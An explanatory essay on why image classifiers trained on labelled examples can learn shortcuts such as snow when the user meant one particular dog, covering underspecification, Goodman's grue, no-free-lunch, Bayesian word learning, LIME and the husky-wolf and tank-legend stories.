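# When an image classifier learns snow and the user wanted one particular dog: labels, shortcuts and intent

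## One set of labels, three possible tasks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one category from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by collecting pictures, asking people to label each with a category, and running a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. This works well enough that people use classifiers to sort photo libraries, read X-rays and moderate websites. But a classifier can match every label and still pick out something its user did not want, because several different categories may fit the same pictures equally well.

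Suppose a woman wants a program that finds photos of her husky, Rex, in her collection. She supplies 100 labelled photos. The fifty she marks "yes" all show Rex on snow, and the fifty she marks "no" all show dogs of other breeds on grass. The example is invented, though the snow comes from a real experiment on huskies and wolves. The scores in the table below come from counting, not from training a classifier.

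The *intended concept* is the category the user wants the classifier to pick out, here photos of Rex. The *labelling scheme* is the rule people used to assign the marks. A *consistent rule* is any rule that gives the right mark on every training photo, and the owner's album has at least three. For the held-out photos in the table, she kept 40 more photos from the same albums out of training, 20 of Rex on snow and 20 of other dogs on grass.

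| Answer "yes" if the photo shows | Training photos right | Held-out photos right | Rex on grass | A beagle on snow | Another husky on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 | no | yes | yes |
| a husky | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 | yes | no | yes |
| Rex | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 | yes | no | no |

The owner wants the answers in the bottom row. Nothing in the two columns of scores favours that row over the others.

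More than three rules fit the album. Suppose a rule can depend only on the dog (Rex, another husky, another breed) and the ground (snow, grass). That makes six kinds of photo. The album contains only two of them, so a rule can answer yes or no on each of the other four, and 2⁴ = 16 different rules fit all 100 photos. Some are odd, such as "Rex, but only on snow". This count excludes rules based on other differences between the two halves of the album, which might include the camera, the season or the amount of white in the frame.

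### What training and testing measure

The textbook chapter *Supervised Learning Foundations* gives the standard vocabulary. A training example is a pair: some input features, which for a photo are the values of its pixels, and a target, here "yes" or "no". In machine learning the target attached to a picture is its *label*. A predictor is a function from inputs to targets, and a classifier is a predictor whose targets come from a fixed finite set. To compare predictors one needs a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction lies from the label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaged over n photos, with f for the predictor, x for a photo and y for its label, it gives the error

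$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i],$$

and accuracy is one minus this. Training procedures usually work with a smoother loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, and change the classifier's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction lowers it.

Rex appears in this formula only through the labels. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this kind of objective as a proxy. The designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, but training reduces the number of mistakes on one given set of labelled images. The paper distinguishes the *ideal specification* (what the designer wants), the *design specification* (the proxy she writes down) and the *revealed specification* (what the system ends up doing). For Rex's owner, these might be "find Rex", "make the fewest mistakes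 on these 100 photos" and "find snow".

Textbooks call the value in a label "ground truth", which can mislead because the owner's "yes" is true of the photo but doesn't record what made it true. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead treats human labels as measurements that reflect both the property of interest and the circumstances of the person labelling. Even careful labelling leaves out a lot of information. A photo of Rex in January, for example, shows a dog, a husky, a snowfield and Rex. In ImageNet, a large image collection that researchers long used to compare classifiers, each picture has only one label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, cite an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones.

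A classifier could score perfectly on its training photos by memorising them, so engineers set some photos aside and test on those. This is called a *held-out test*, and its images come from the same source as the training images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* presents this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on, in which engineers can do anything they like with the training set and then rank the models by their results on the test set.

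Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the error on the test photos from the expected error, which is the average over the whole population the photos were drawn from. The test error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, are independent samples from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. The owner's test can meet all three conditions. If she held out 40,000 photos instead of 40, the snow rule would still get every one right, and she could correctly conclude that it makes almost no mistakes *on photos like these*. The problem is that Rex always stands on snow in that population.

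When summer comes, the owner runs the program on photos from July, which differ from the training images. The lecture notes *Distribution Shift* define *distribution shift* as any difference between the distributions of the training and test data, and call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*. The July photos are an example of covariate shift, since Rex is the same dog and only the scenery has changed. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* states that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the two distributions relate.

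### Where the word "shortcut" comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave one name to failures of this sort, which researchers had described under many. It defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to more challenging conditions. The paper sorts decision rules into nested groups. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass a held-out test. Rules that work on the training images but not on fresh ones of the same kind have overfitted. The rules that pass include shortcuts and the intended solution, but only the intended solution keeps working when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

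Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network (a classifier made of layers of adjustable numerical units) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three work equally well on held-out images with the same placement. The network had learned location, and when they moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. The researchers remark that the network could not have inferred from the training data which solution they intended. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. The architecture therefore helped determine which rule the network learned.

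The word now refers to the feature as often as to the rule. Here, a *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in words, expresses the precondition as a formula, which requires the mutual information between the task and some irrelevant visual cue to be greater than zero in the training data. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In the owner's album, the mutual information between Rex and snow is one bit, the maximum for two yes-or-no facts.

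Snow is a clear shortcut. "Husky" is a less clear one, because Rex is a husky and any rule that finds him will probably use some features of the breed. The husky rule is wrong because it doesn't distinguish Rex from other huskies. It fails in the way Geirhos and colleagues describe, passing the held-out test and then failing when other huskies appear, but a person checking the backgrounds of the photos for suspicious features would not find it.

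### Three causes of failure

If the program misses Rex in July or returns every husky in the park, the fault may lie in the labels, the choice of photos or the training procedure. Each of these faults needs a different fix.

A *scheme mismatch* occurs when the labels record a different category from the intended one. Suppose a relative sorted the photos and marked every husky "yes", so that 40 of the fifty "yes" photos show Rex and ten show a neighbour's husky, also on snow. Now "husky" and "snow" score 100 and the rule the owner wants scores 90. A procedure that reduces errors will favour either of those rules over hers, and more photos sorted the same way will not help. This can easily happen because a stranger hired to label the photos could recognise a husky but not Rex, and ready-made labels are no more specific than breed. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that 120 of the 1,000 categories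 in the ImageNet competition are dog breeds.

In *Agile Modeling* (2023), Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues studied the mismatch with 14 volunteers, each of whom built a classifier for one concept. One volunteer, given "stop sign", counted only real signs in traffic and excluded drawings, stickers and posters. Another person could reasonably have included them. For the harder and more nuanced concepts, classifiers trained on the user's own labels did better than those trained on paid crowd workers' labels, even when the crowd had labelled five times as many images. The comparison favours the users' labels because each user's own ratings also served as the test, but those ratings are the relevant standard for judging whether one person got what she asked for.

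In a later study, *Agile Deliberation* (2025), Wang, Stretcu and colleagues interviewed professional content moderators and concluded that people often begin with a vague idea of their category and refine it as they meet borderline images. The Rex example leaves this difficulty out, because the owner knows her dog and her only problem is getting that knowledge into the classifier.

In a *coverage gap*, the situation in the table, the labels are right and consistent with the owner's wish, but no training photo separates Rex from snow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training set-up underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about equally good held-out scores. If that score is the only basis for selection, it is arbitrary which of these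 predictors training returns. In their experiments, classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, did equally well on held-out data, but their results diverged on tests for particular weaknesses.

That divergence helps distinguish underspecification from what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. In a structural failure, the best-scoring predictor is necessarily a wrong one, so every well-trained copy should show the same defect. The relative's husky labels produce a structural failure. Correct labels can too, so the three causes given here do not cover every case. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information from the doctor's examination that was nowhere else in the picture. If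 so, a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse.

*Feature preference* is the tendency of a training method to rely on one predictive feature more than another. Suppose the owner adds three correctly labelled photos of Rex on grass and three of other dogs on snow. The Rex rule now gets all 106 photos right, and the snow rule gets 100. A classifier trained on these photos may still rely mostly on snow, perhaps memorising the six exceptions.

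*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the best reason to expect this. It distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could set the two separately. Each dataset had a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was at best equally reliable. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured only the reliance beyond that. When they made the shortcut available enough by amplifying its signal in the input, neural networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This preference was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models, which can only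 add up weighted inputs, were relatively unbiased, so the preference cannot come from the data alone.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour partly predicted the label and its size determined how available it was. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one. They suggest that this may be why classifiers so often rely on the background, which tends to fill more of the picture than the object does. These pictures are very different from photographs of dogs, and the core feature in these datasets was itself unreliable, whereas Rex's presence always determines the owner's label. Availability and predictiveness also may not be fully separable. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available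 as its correlation with the true label rose. If that also holds for the owner's photographs, an album in which Rex is nearly always on snow would make snow easier to learn as well as more predictive.

An owner who suspects snow can photograph Rex on grass and other breeds on snow until the ground no longer predicts the label. With fifty new photos of each kind, the snow rule gets 100 of 200 right, no better than a coin toss, but "husky" and "Rex" both get all 200. Test sets can also use these swapped combinations, and one that contains all of them is called a *crossed test*. Of the sixteen rules that fitted the first album, four still fit, and they differ only in how they label other huskies. To rule out "husky", the owner needs photos of huskies other than Rex, labelled "no", and someone worried about snow would have had no particular reason to take them.

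## Arguments: why labelled examples leave the intended concept open

If the owner adds photos of other huskies, on snow and on grass, and labels them all "no", only one of the sixteen rules survives. But the count of sixteen assumes that a rule can depend only on the dog and the ground. Suppose a rule may also depend on which of two cameras took the photo, and the owner has only ever used her phone. There are then twelve kinds of photo, and her labels cover six of them, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything she has labelled. She could borrow a second camera, but a rule could also depend on the year, and all her photos come from the same year.

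### Grue, bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as *grue* if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the two claims imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after that date.

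Goodman answered the objection that grue is contrived because its definition, unlike green's, mentions a date. He replied that which definition needs a date depends on the words one starts with. *Bleen* is the reverse of grue, so a bleen thing is blue if someone has examined it before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define green, as "grue if examined before then, and bleen if not".

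Goodman argued that neither the logical form of a hypothesis nor its fit to past observations can settle whether to extend it to new cases. He still thought that people are right to extend "green" to new emeralds, because they have used the word in many past predictions. He called such words *entrenched*. In Rex's case, entrenchment would eliminate a rule like "Rex until the end of May, and after that any dog on grass". It would not eliminate a rule based on snow, because people have been making predictions about snow for much longer than they have known Rex.

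The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar argument about learning programs in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He defined *bias* as anything, apart from consistency with the training examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. A learner without bias starts with every possible rule, drops those that contradict a label, and classifies new photos by a majority vote of the remaining rules. Of the sixteen rules that fit the owner's first album, eight accept a photo of Rex on grass and eight reject it. The vote also ties for a beagle on snow and for every other kind of photo she has not labelled, because each remaining rule can be paired with another that differs only on that kind. If she labels Rex on grass "yes", eight rules remain, and they split four to four on the beagle. The learner can therefore classify only the kinds of photo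 she has already labelled.

In 1996 David Wolpert turned the tied vote into a theorem about averages, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It is one of several results that researchers call *no-free-lunch theorems*. Take any training set and count errors only on inputs outside it. Average over every possible way of labelling those inputs, with equal weight on each. All learning algorithms then have the same expected error. For m new photos with yes-or-no labels, if a(x) is the answer an algorithm gives on photo x and f(x) is the true label, the average is

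$$\frac{1}{2^{m}}\sum_{f}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a(x_j)\neq f(x_j)]=\frac{1}{2}.$$

In this simple case, the proof is that whatever label the algorithm gives a new photo, exactly half of the possible labellings give it the other label. Averaged over all possible labellings, an algorithm that picked the rule with the most training mistakes would therefore do just as well on new photos as one that picked the rule with the fewest.

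Some learning methods can still be better than others in practice, because the theorem gives every labelling the same weight and nearly all labellings are noise. Forty photos have 2⁴⁰ possible labellings, about a trillion. There are fewer than 2²¹ strings of 20 bits or less, so however labellings are encoded, at most one in about 500,000 has a description that short. A method that favours patterns over noise will beat guessing wherever the world contains patterns, which is presumably why classifiers work.

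The theorem doesn't explain the owner's trouble either. A method could discard all the noise and still be left with snow, husky and Rex, which are all ordinary patterns. These arguments imply that something besides the labels has to determine which one the classifier learns. It need not be fixed in advance. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, hold that some constraints on a learner's hypotheses must be innate but that the learner can acquire the rest.

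### Definitions and distinctions

An *ostensive definition* explains a concept by pointing to examples and leaving the listener to generalise. In the essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Stuart Armstrong compares it with two other kinds. An intensional definition builds a concept out of other concepts, as in "bachelors are unmarried males". An extensional definition lists all the members, such as the countries of the European Union. Armstrong contrasts these three kinds of definition with a *distinction*, which is a test that separates the members of a category from everything else within some environment, meaning the range of things one expects to meet.

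One of the essay's examples is the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds. Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man, and Plato added "with broad flat nails". According to Armstrong, the original phrase distinguished humans well enough in Athens, where plucked chickens did not walk about. Plato did not consider whether the chicken might be human. He already had a concept of a human, which he had learned from examples, and he changed the phrase to fit it.

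In the main example, someone has only ever seen small black dogs, and has never seen any other black animal or black object of that size. "Is it small and black?" is then a perfect test for dogs. Later this person travels and meets dogs of every shape and colour, along with a lot of black rocks. Extending their concept of a dog should lead them to the usual category, but if they extend the test instead, they will accept the rocks and reject white poodles. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically go wrong on unfamiliar data by extending the test, and compares them to a nail factory whose managers make each nail heavier once they are judged on the weight of its output.

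Snow in the owner's album fits this description well, because it separates the labelled photos perfectly but is useless for recognising Rex in July. The account is less helpful about what the network should have learned instead. It relies on examples having a "natural" extension into the wider environment, and Armstrong grants that there could be many candidates. Given fifty photos of one husky on snow, a stranger might easily find "husky" the natural extension. "Natural" therefore has the same role as bias in Mitchell's argument, which is to select among generalisations that fit the examples, and the owner's idea of what is natural depends on knowing Rex.

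Armstrong's partial answer is that people rarely generalise from the examples alone. They place a new thing among concepts they already have. Someone who meets a dog for the first time can see that it is a living animal, and knows from experience with other objects that it will be the same dog tomorrow. This knowledge would help a good deal with Rex, since a person who knows that animals persist and move around has a reason to discount the snow. Armstrong suggests giving a program similar knowledge, either through many images of animals changing pose or by telling it that dogs are animate, but the essay reports no experiment.

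The essay also claims that when a concept is extended in stages, the result can depend on the order of the stages. Suppose a learner again starts with small black dogs, and the next environment adds wolves and Saint Bernards. The learner might count both as dogs and come to regard that as the meaning of the word. When it then meets all the other animals, it ends up with a category of dogs and wolves. A learner that didn't count Saint Bernards as dogs at the middle stage might end up with a category of small dogs. One that went directly from small black dogs to the full range of animals would end up with a category of dogs.

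A reader who commented on the essay found the general claim plausible but the dog example much less so, and could not think of a more intuitive case. The middle step is probably the weak one, because the learner has to treat a provisional grouping as settled. If the learner kept the original examples and started again from them at each stage, the order would not matter.

Photo software might supply a better case, because a program can train on its own earlier answers. Suppose the owner's program has narrowed the choice to "Rex" or "husky" and sorts the winter photos first, many of which show the neighbour's husky. It puts both dogs in the album, the owner doesn't check, and the program trains on its answers as new labels. Only "husky" now fits the labels. If the program had started with summer photos in which Rex was the only husky, every photo it added would have shown Rex, and the labels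 would still fit both readings.

### Why people often guess right

Children face much the same problem as the owner's program. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) imagine a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, running things or just Max. It could even mean dogs first observed before next Monday and cats first observed later, which is another version of grue. Yet two- and three-year-olds are remarkably good at working out what such words cover from a few examples, often without being told what the words don't cover.

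This is partly because children hardly consider most of these meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum describe earlier experiments in which three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object rather than a part of it. Children who learned a new word for a German shepherd preferred to extend it to a poodle rather than a bone. By 18 months, children also use a speaker's gaze to work out which object a word refers to. Habits like these would nearly rule out snow as the meaning of "Rex", but they depend on a person looking or pointing at something. An adult can point at the dog itself, but the owner's "yes" applies to the whole picture, including the snow.

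These habits still leave the child to choose between Dalmatian, dog and animal, and for this Xu and Tenenbaum use Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability p(h) for each candidate meaning h. After seeing a set of examples X, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of getting those examples if h were the right meaning:

$$p(h\mid X)\propto p(X\mid h)\,p(h).$$

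Suppose the examples are random draws from the things that the word covers. If h covers |h| things, each of them has probability 1/|h| of coming up, and n independent examples have likelihood

$$p(X\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

provided that h covers all of them. Otherwise the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*. Among the meanings that fit, smaller ones gain over larger ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If someone calls one Dalmatian a "fep", the word could easily mean dog. If the first four feps are all Dalmatians, that would be a suspicious coincidence unless the word means Dalmatian.

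They tested this on 22 students, who saw one or three photos with a made-up name and then chose the other things with that name from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After a single example, say a Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the pictures from the same narrow category (other Dalmatians), 76% of those that matched only at the middle level (other dogs) and 9% of those that matched only at the broadest level (other animals). After three Dalmatians, the middle-level figure fell to 16%, even though the two extra photos were still consistent with the name meaning "dog". After three dogs of different breeds, it was 91%. These percentages are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, so the results for dogs alone may have been somewhat different.

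Three- and four-year-olds showed a similar but noisier pattern. In one experiment with 36 children, the experimenter either named one object three times or named three similar objects once each. Children accepted 40% of the middle-level matches in the first condition and 6% in the second. They heard the word three times in both conditions, so the difference must come from the number of examples.

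The same calculation applies to Rex. Suppose a shared photo library holds 200 photos of Rex, 2,000 of huskies and 10,000 of dogs on snow, and the learner initially strongly favours snow. It then sees photos of Rex on snow, which it assumes are random draws from the intended concept. With these invented numbers, the probabilities change as follows.

| Examples seen | Rex | Husky | Dog on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
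| 0 | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 1 | 56.2% | 28.1% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The last row comes from comparing 0.05/200³, 0.25/2,000³ and 0.70/10,000³. The first is about 200 times the second and about 9,000 times the third, despite its low prior.

### How the examples were chosen

All of this depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose instead that someone draws photos at random, without regard to the concept, and the owner then labels them. The chance of drawing any particular photo is the same whichever rule is right, and every consistent rule predicts its label with certainty. The likelihoods are therefore equal, so each consistent rule keeps its prior. "Snow" stays at 70% after three photos of Rex on snow, and would after three thousand. Only a photo that the rules would label differently can change the odds, and the owner's album contains none.

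Psychologists call the first arrangement *strong sampling* and the second *weak sampling*. Ordinary classifier training is closer to weak sampling. The error formula counts mistakes on the photos supplied and has no term for how many other photos a rule would accept. The network's architecture and training method still make it more likely to learn some rules than others, but the error formula does not score a rule better for explaining why all fifty "yes" photos show the same dog.

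Some evidence suggests that people take the source of examples into account. In a separate 2007 study by the same two researchers, participants saw three examples of a word, all from one narrow category. Either a teacher who knew the word chose all three, or participants saw one and picked the other two themselves. Participants extended the word more broadly when they had picked examples themselves, as the theory predicts. But the study had only 14 adults and 24 children.

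Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the original experiment five times, recruiting 500 people for the largest repeat. All five differences were in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant. Pooling these results with the original ones gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the 1.49 that the first study found in adults.

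In the first of these replications, many participants would not extend the new word to any other object, which is closer to the owner's case. Lewis and Frank added what they called "proper name" trials to later versions to find out why, but their main analysis excluded participants who responded this way. In the original Mr. Frog experiments, the instructions were to find the *other* feps, which implies that there were some. So these experiments test how people choose between a breed and dogs in general, and they provide little evidence about whether people can tell that a label belongs to one individual.

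Later work supports the finding that people generalise more narrowly from three examples than from one, but the effect depends on the order of the trials. Other researchers had found that it vanished when participants saw the examples one after another instead of together. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran twelve experiments with 50 people each to find out why. The effect was large in all six experiments where the single-example trials came first, whether the pictures appeared together or one after another. In the six where the three-example trials came first, it disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians treated the later single one as a fourth. If so, participants were still reasoning from coincidences, but they were counting more examples than the experimenters intended.

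Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, argues that the effect does not prove Bayesian reasoning. In Caplan's rival model, a learner forms a tentative meaning from the features of the objects it has seen and revises it when later examples fit badly. This learner also narrows its guesses, but without ever comparing a full set of hypotheses. Caplan also reanalyses existing data and finds that the timing of the examples has a separate effect, which a purely statistical account does not predict. The arithmetic for Rex doesn't depend on which account of human learning is correct.

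Relying on the size principle creates a more serious problem. All the owner's examples show Rex on snow, and "Rex on snow" is a smaller category than "Rex". Suppose 60 of the 200 photos of Rex have snow in them, and the learner gives "Rex on snow" a prior of only 0.001, taken from the share for dogs on snow. After three examples, "Rex on snow" has 42% of the probability, against 57% for "Rex". After ten, it is more than 3,000 times as probable as "Rex". The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the owner drew her photos at random from all the photos of Rex. Because she took them in winter, a learner that makes this assumption will include winter in the concept it learns.

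Xu and Tenenbaum use the prior to exclude categories like this. Their candidate meanings form a tree, which they built from participants' ratings of how similar the objects were, and every set of objects outside the tree has probability zero. They also explain why some such restriction is unavoidable. If every possible set had the same prior, the size principle would always favour the set containing only the examples, and the learner would never generalise, like Mitchell's learner without a bias. The size principle can therefore help to choose between "Rex" and "husky", but only after something else has excluded "Rex on snow".

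### Whether a network that learns snow has made a mistake

The argument so far assumes that a classifier that detects snow has made a mistake, but one could reply that it hasn't. A network has two outputs, and people attach the words "yes" and "no" to them. During training, the labels are only a pattern of ones and zeros over a hundred photos, and a rule based on snow reproduces that pattern exactly.

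If Rex's owner had swapped "yes" and "no" throughout, training would have gone just as well and produced the opposite classifier. And if a relative marks every husky "yes", a network that finds huskies has learned what the labels record. We can't reasonably expect it to infer that the relative should have marked only Rex.

But the reply cannot show that snow was the *right* thing to learn. If the labels mean only the pattern they form across the hundred photos, they imply nothing about a photo taken in July that isn't among them. Sixteen rules fit that pattern equally well, so preferring snow to the other fifteen requires a further reason, such as simplicity. That reason lies outside the labels just as much as the owner's intention does, but the owner made the labels to serve her intention, not to pick out the simplest rule.

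Whether the network has made a mistake also depends on the standard used to judge it. The snow classifier has no training error, but by the owner's standard it makes a mistake every time it returns a photo of another dog in the snow. This is true even if she never wrote down a definition of Rex. Plato could tell that a plucked chicken was not human, even though it fit his definition of a human as a featherless biped.

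The reply has some force when the user has not made up her mind, like some of the content moderators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed. If a user has never considered whether a drawing of a stop sign counts as a stop sign, a classifier that accepts the drawing does not go against her intentions, and she may reasonably decide either way when she sees it. Rex on grass is not a borderline case, because his owner would recognise him immediately.

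## Controlled experiments: what classifiers learn when snow and label coincide

The labels in the owner's album fit many rules, so we can't determine from the labels alone which one a real classifier would learn. To study this, researchers have built training sets in which an irrelevant feature, most famously snow, coincides with the label, trained classifiers on them, and tested those classifiers on images where the feature and the label no longer coincide.

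### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) needed a classifier with a known fault to test their new method for explaining a classifier's answers. They picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. (Rex's album is the reverse, with the husky on the snow.) They ran each photo through Inception, a network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and fed the numbers from one of its early layers into a logistic regression. This simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

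They then tested the classifier on 60 more photos. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The set-up made this result likely. Early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges and small patches of colour, so the logistic regression had plenty of information about white ground and little about the shape of a muzzle. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report a second classifier trained on wolves and huskies with mixed backgrounds, so we can't tell how well the same method would have done with better photos. They write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to see whether people would notice.

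The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photos with explanations showing which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

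| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the sample was small and there was no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway. Naming snow and distrusting the classifier also did not always go together. Before the explanations, 17 students did not trust the classifier but only 12 had named snow, so at least five had some other reason. Afterwards, three still trusted it but only two had not named snow, so at least one student named snow and trusted the classifier anyway.

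The "before" column may matter more for Rex's owner. More than half of these trained students didn't mention snow, even though the ten photos included both of the mistakes that reveal the classifier's reliance on it. A held-out test drawn from the same source as the training photos would have contained neither mistake.

People often retell the experiment as an accident. According to a University of California, Irvine news item about a talk by Singh, one of his students made the classifier in a few hours and it "seemed to work—at first". The item omits that the researchers had chosen the photos to produce the fault. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn snow and that people can miss it, but not how often this happens by accident.

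### How LIME explains an answer

The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME changes the picture and records how the classifier's output changes, without using the classifier's internals.

Suppose the classifier has called a husky on snow a wolf. LIME first divides the photo into *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar pixels, such as an ear or a stretch of snow. It makes many copies of the photo, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. If the probability of "wolf" stays near 90% without the ear but falls to 20% without the snow, the snow must matter more. To combine all these comparisons, LIME fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list of visible patches. It chooses the model g that minimises

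$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where z is an altered copy of the photo x, z′ records which patches are visible in it, and f(z) is the classifier's probability of "wolf". The factor π gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. LIME also limits how many patches g may use, so that a person can take in the result. The user then sees the patches with the largest positive weights, with the rest of the photo greyed out.

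The linear model only has to be accurate near one photo, which is why the name includes "local". Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds what a classifier really uses by applying it to text classifiers simple enough that they already knew which words mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. But patches can't express every rule. If Rex's owner used LIME, it might well highlight the same dog whether the classifier had learned "Rex" or "husky".

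### A better score and a worse classifier

The same paper also describes an experiment with an unplanned fault. The researchers trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. But the explanations highlighted words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

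The researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject to estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere. They trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup messages right | New web pages right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful outside the newsgroups. The cleaned classifier was not good either. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways, so leftover header words are probably not the only reason for its lower score.

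Two classifiers can also have nearly the same accuracy on validation data but differ much more on test data. In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in the final test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of classifiers until they had some whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least five.

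People with no training in machine learning were able to improve the newsgroup classifier. The researchers recruited them online, showed them explanations and asked them to cross out words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, accuracy on the web pages had risen considerably, although the workers never saw those pages. Each classifier took under eleven minutes of work. The workers could improve it because they knew that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, a fact the labels did not record.

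### The tank detector that probably never existed

People were telling a similar story long before the husky experiment. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network classifies every held-out photo correctly but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that all the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In a version the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008, there are 50 training photos of each kind, as in Rex's album.

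In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and looked for the original. The versions differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, whether they appeared in sun or under cloud, and whether the network had learned clouds, shadows or a difference in film development. None of them traces back to a report by the people who supposedly did the work.

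Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began as a question. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks in pictures, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and a colleague published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Gwern thinks theirs may have been the talk Fredkin heard. Their paper mentions no such failure, and their method discarded overall brightness. The Army then classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have stopped the rumour.

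By 1992 the story had reached Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" in an article. Hubert Dreyfus told it again in a book that year, in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend.

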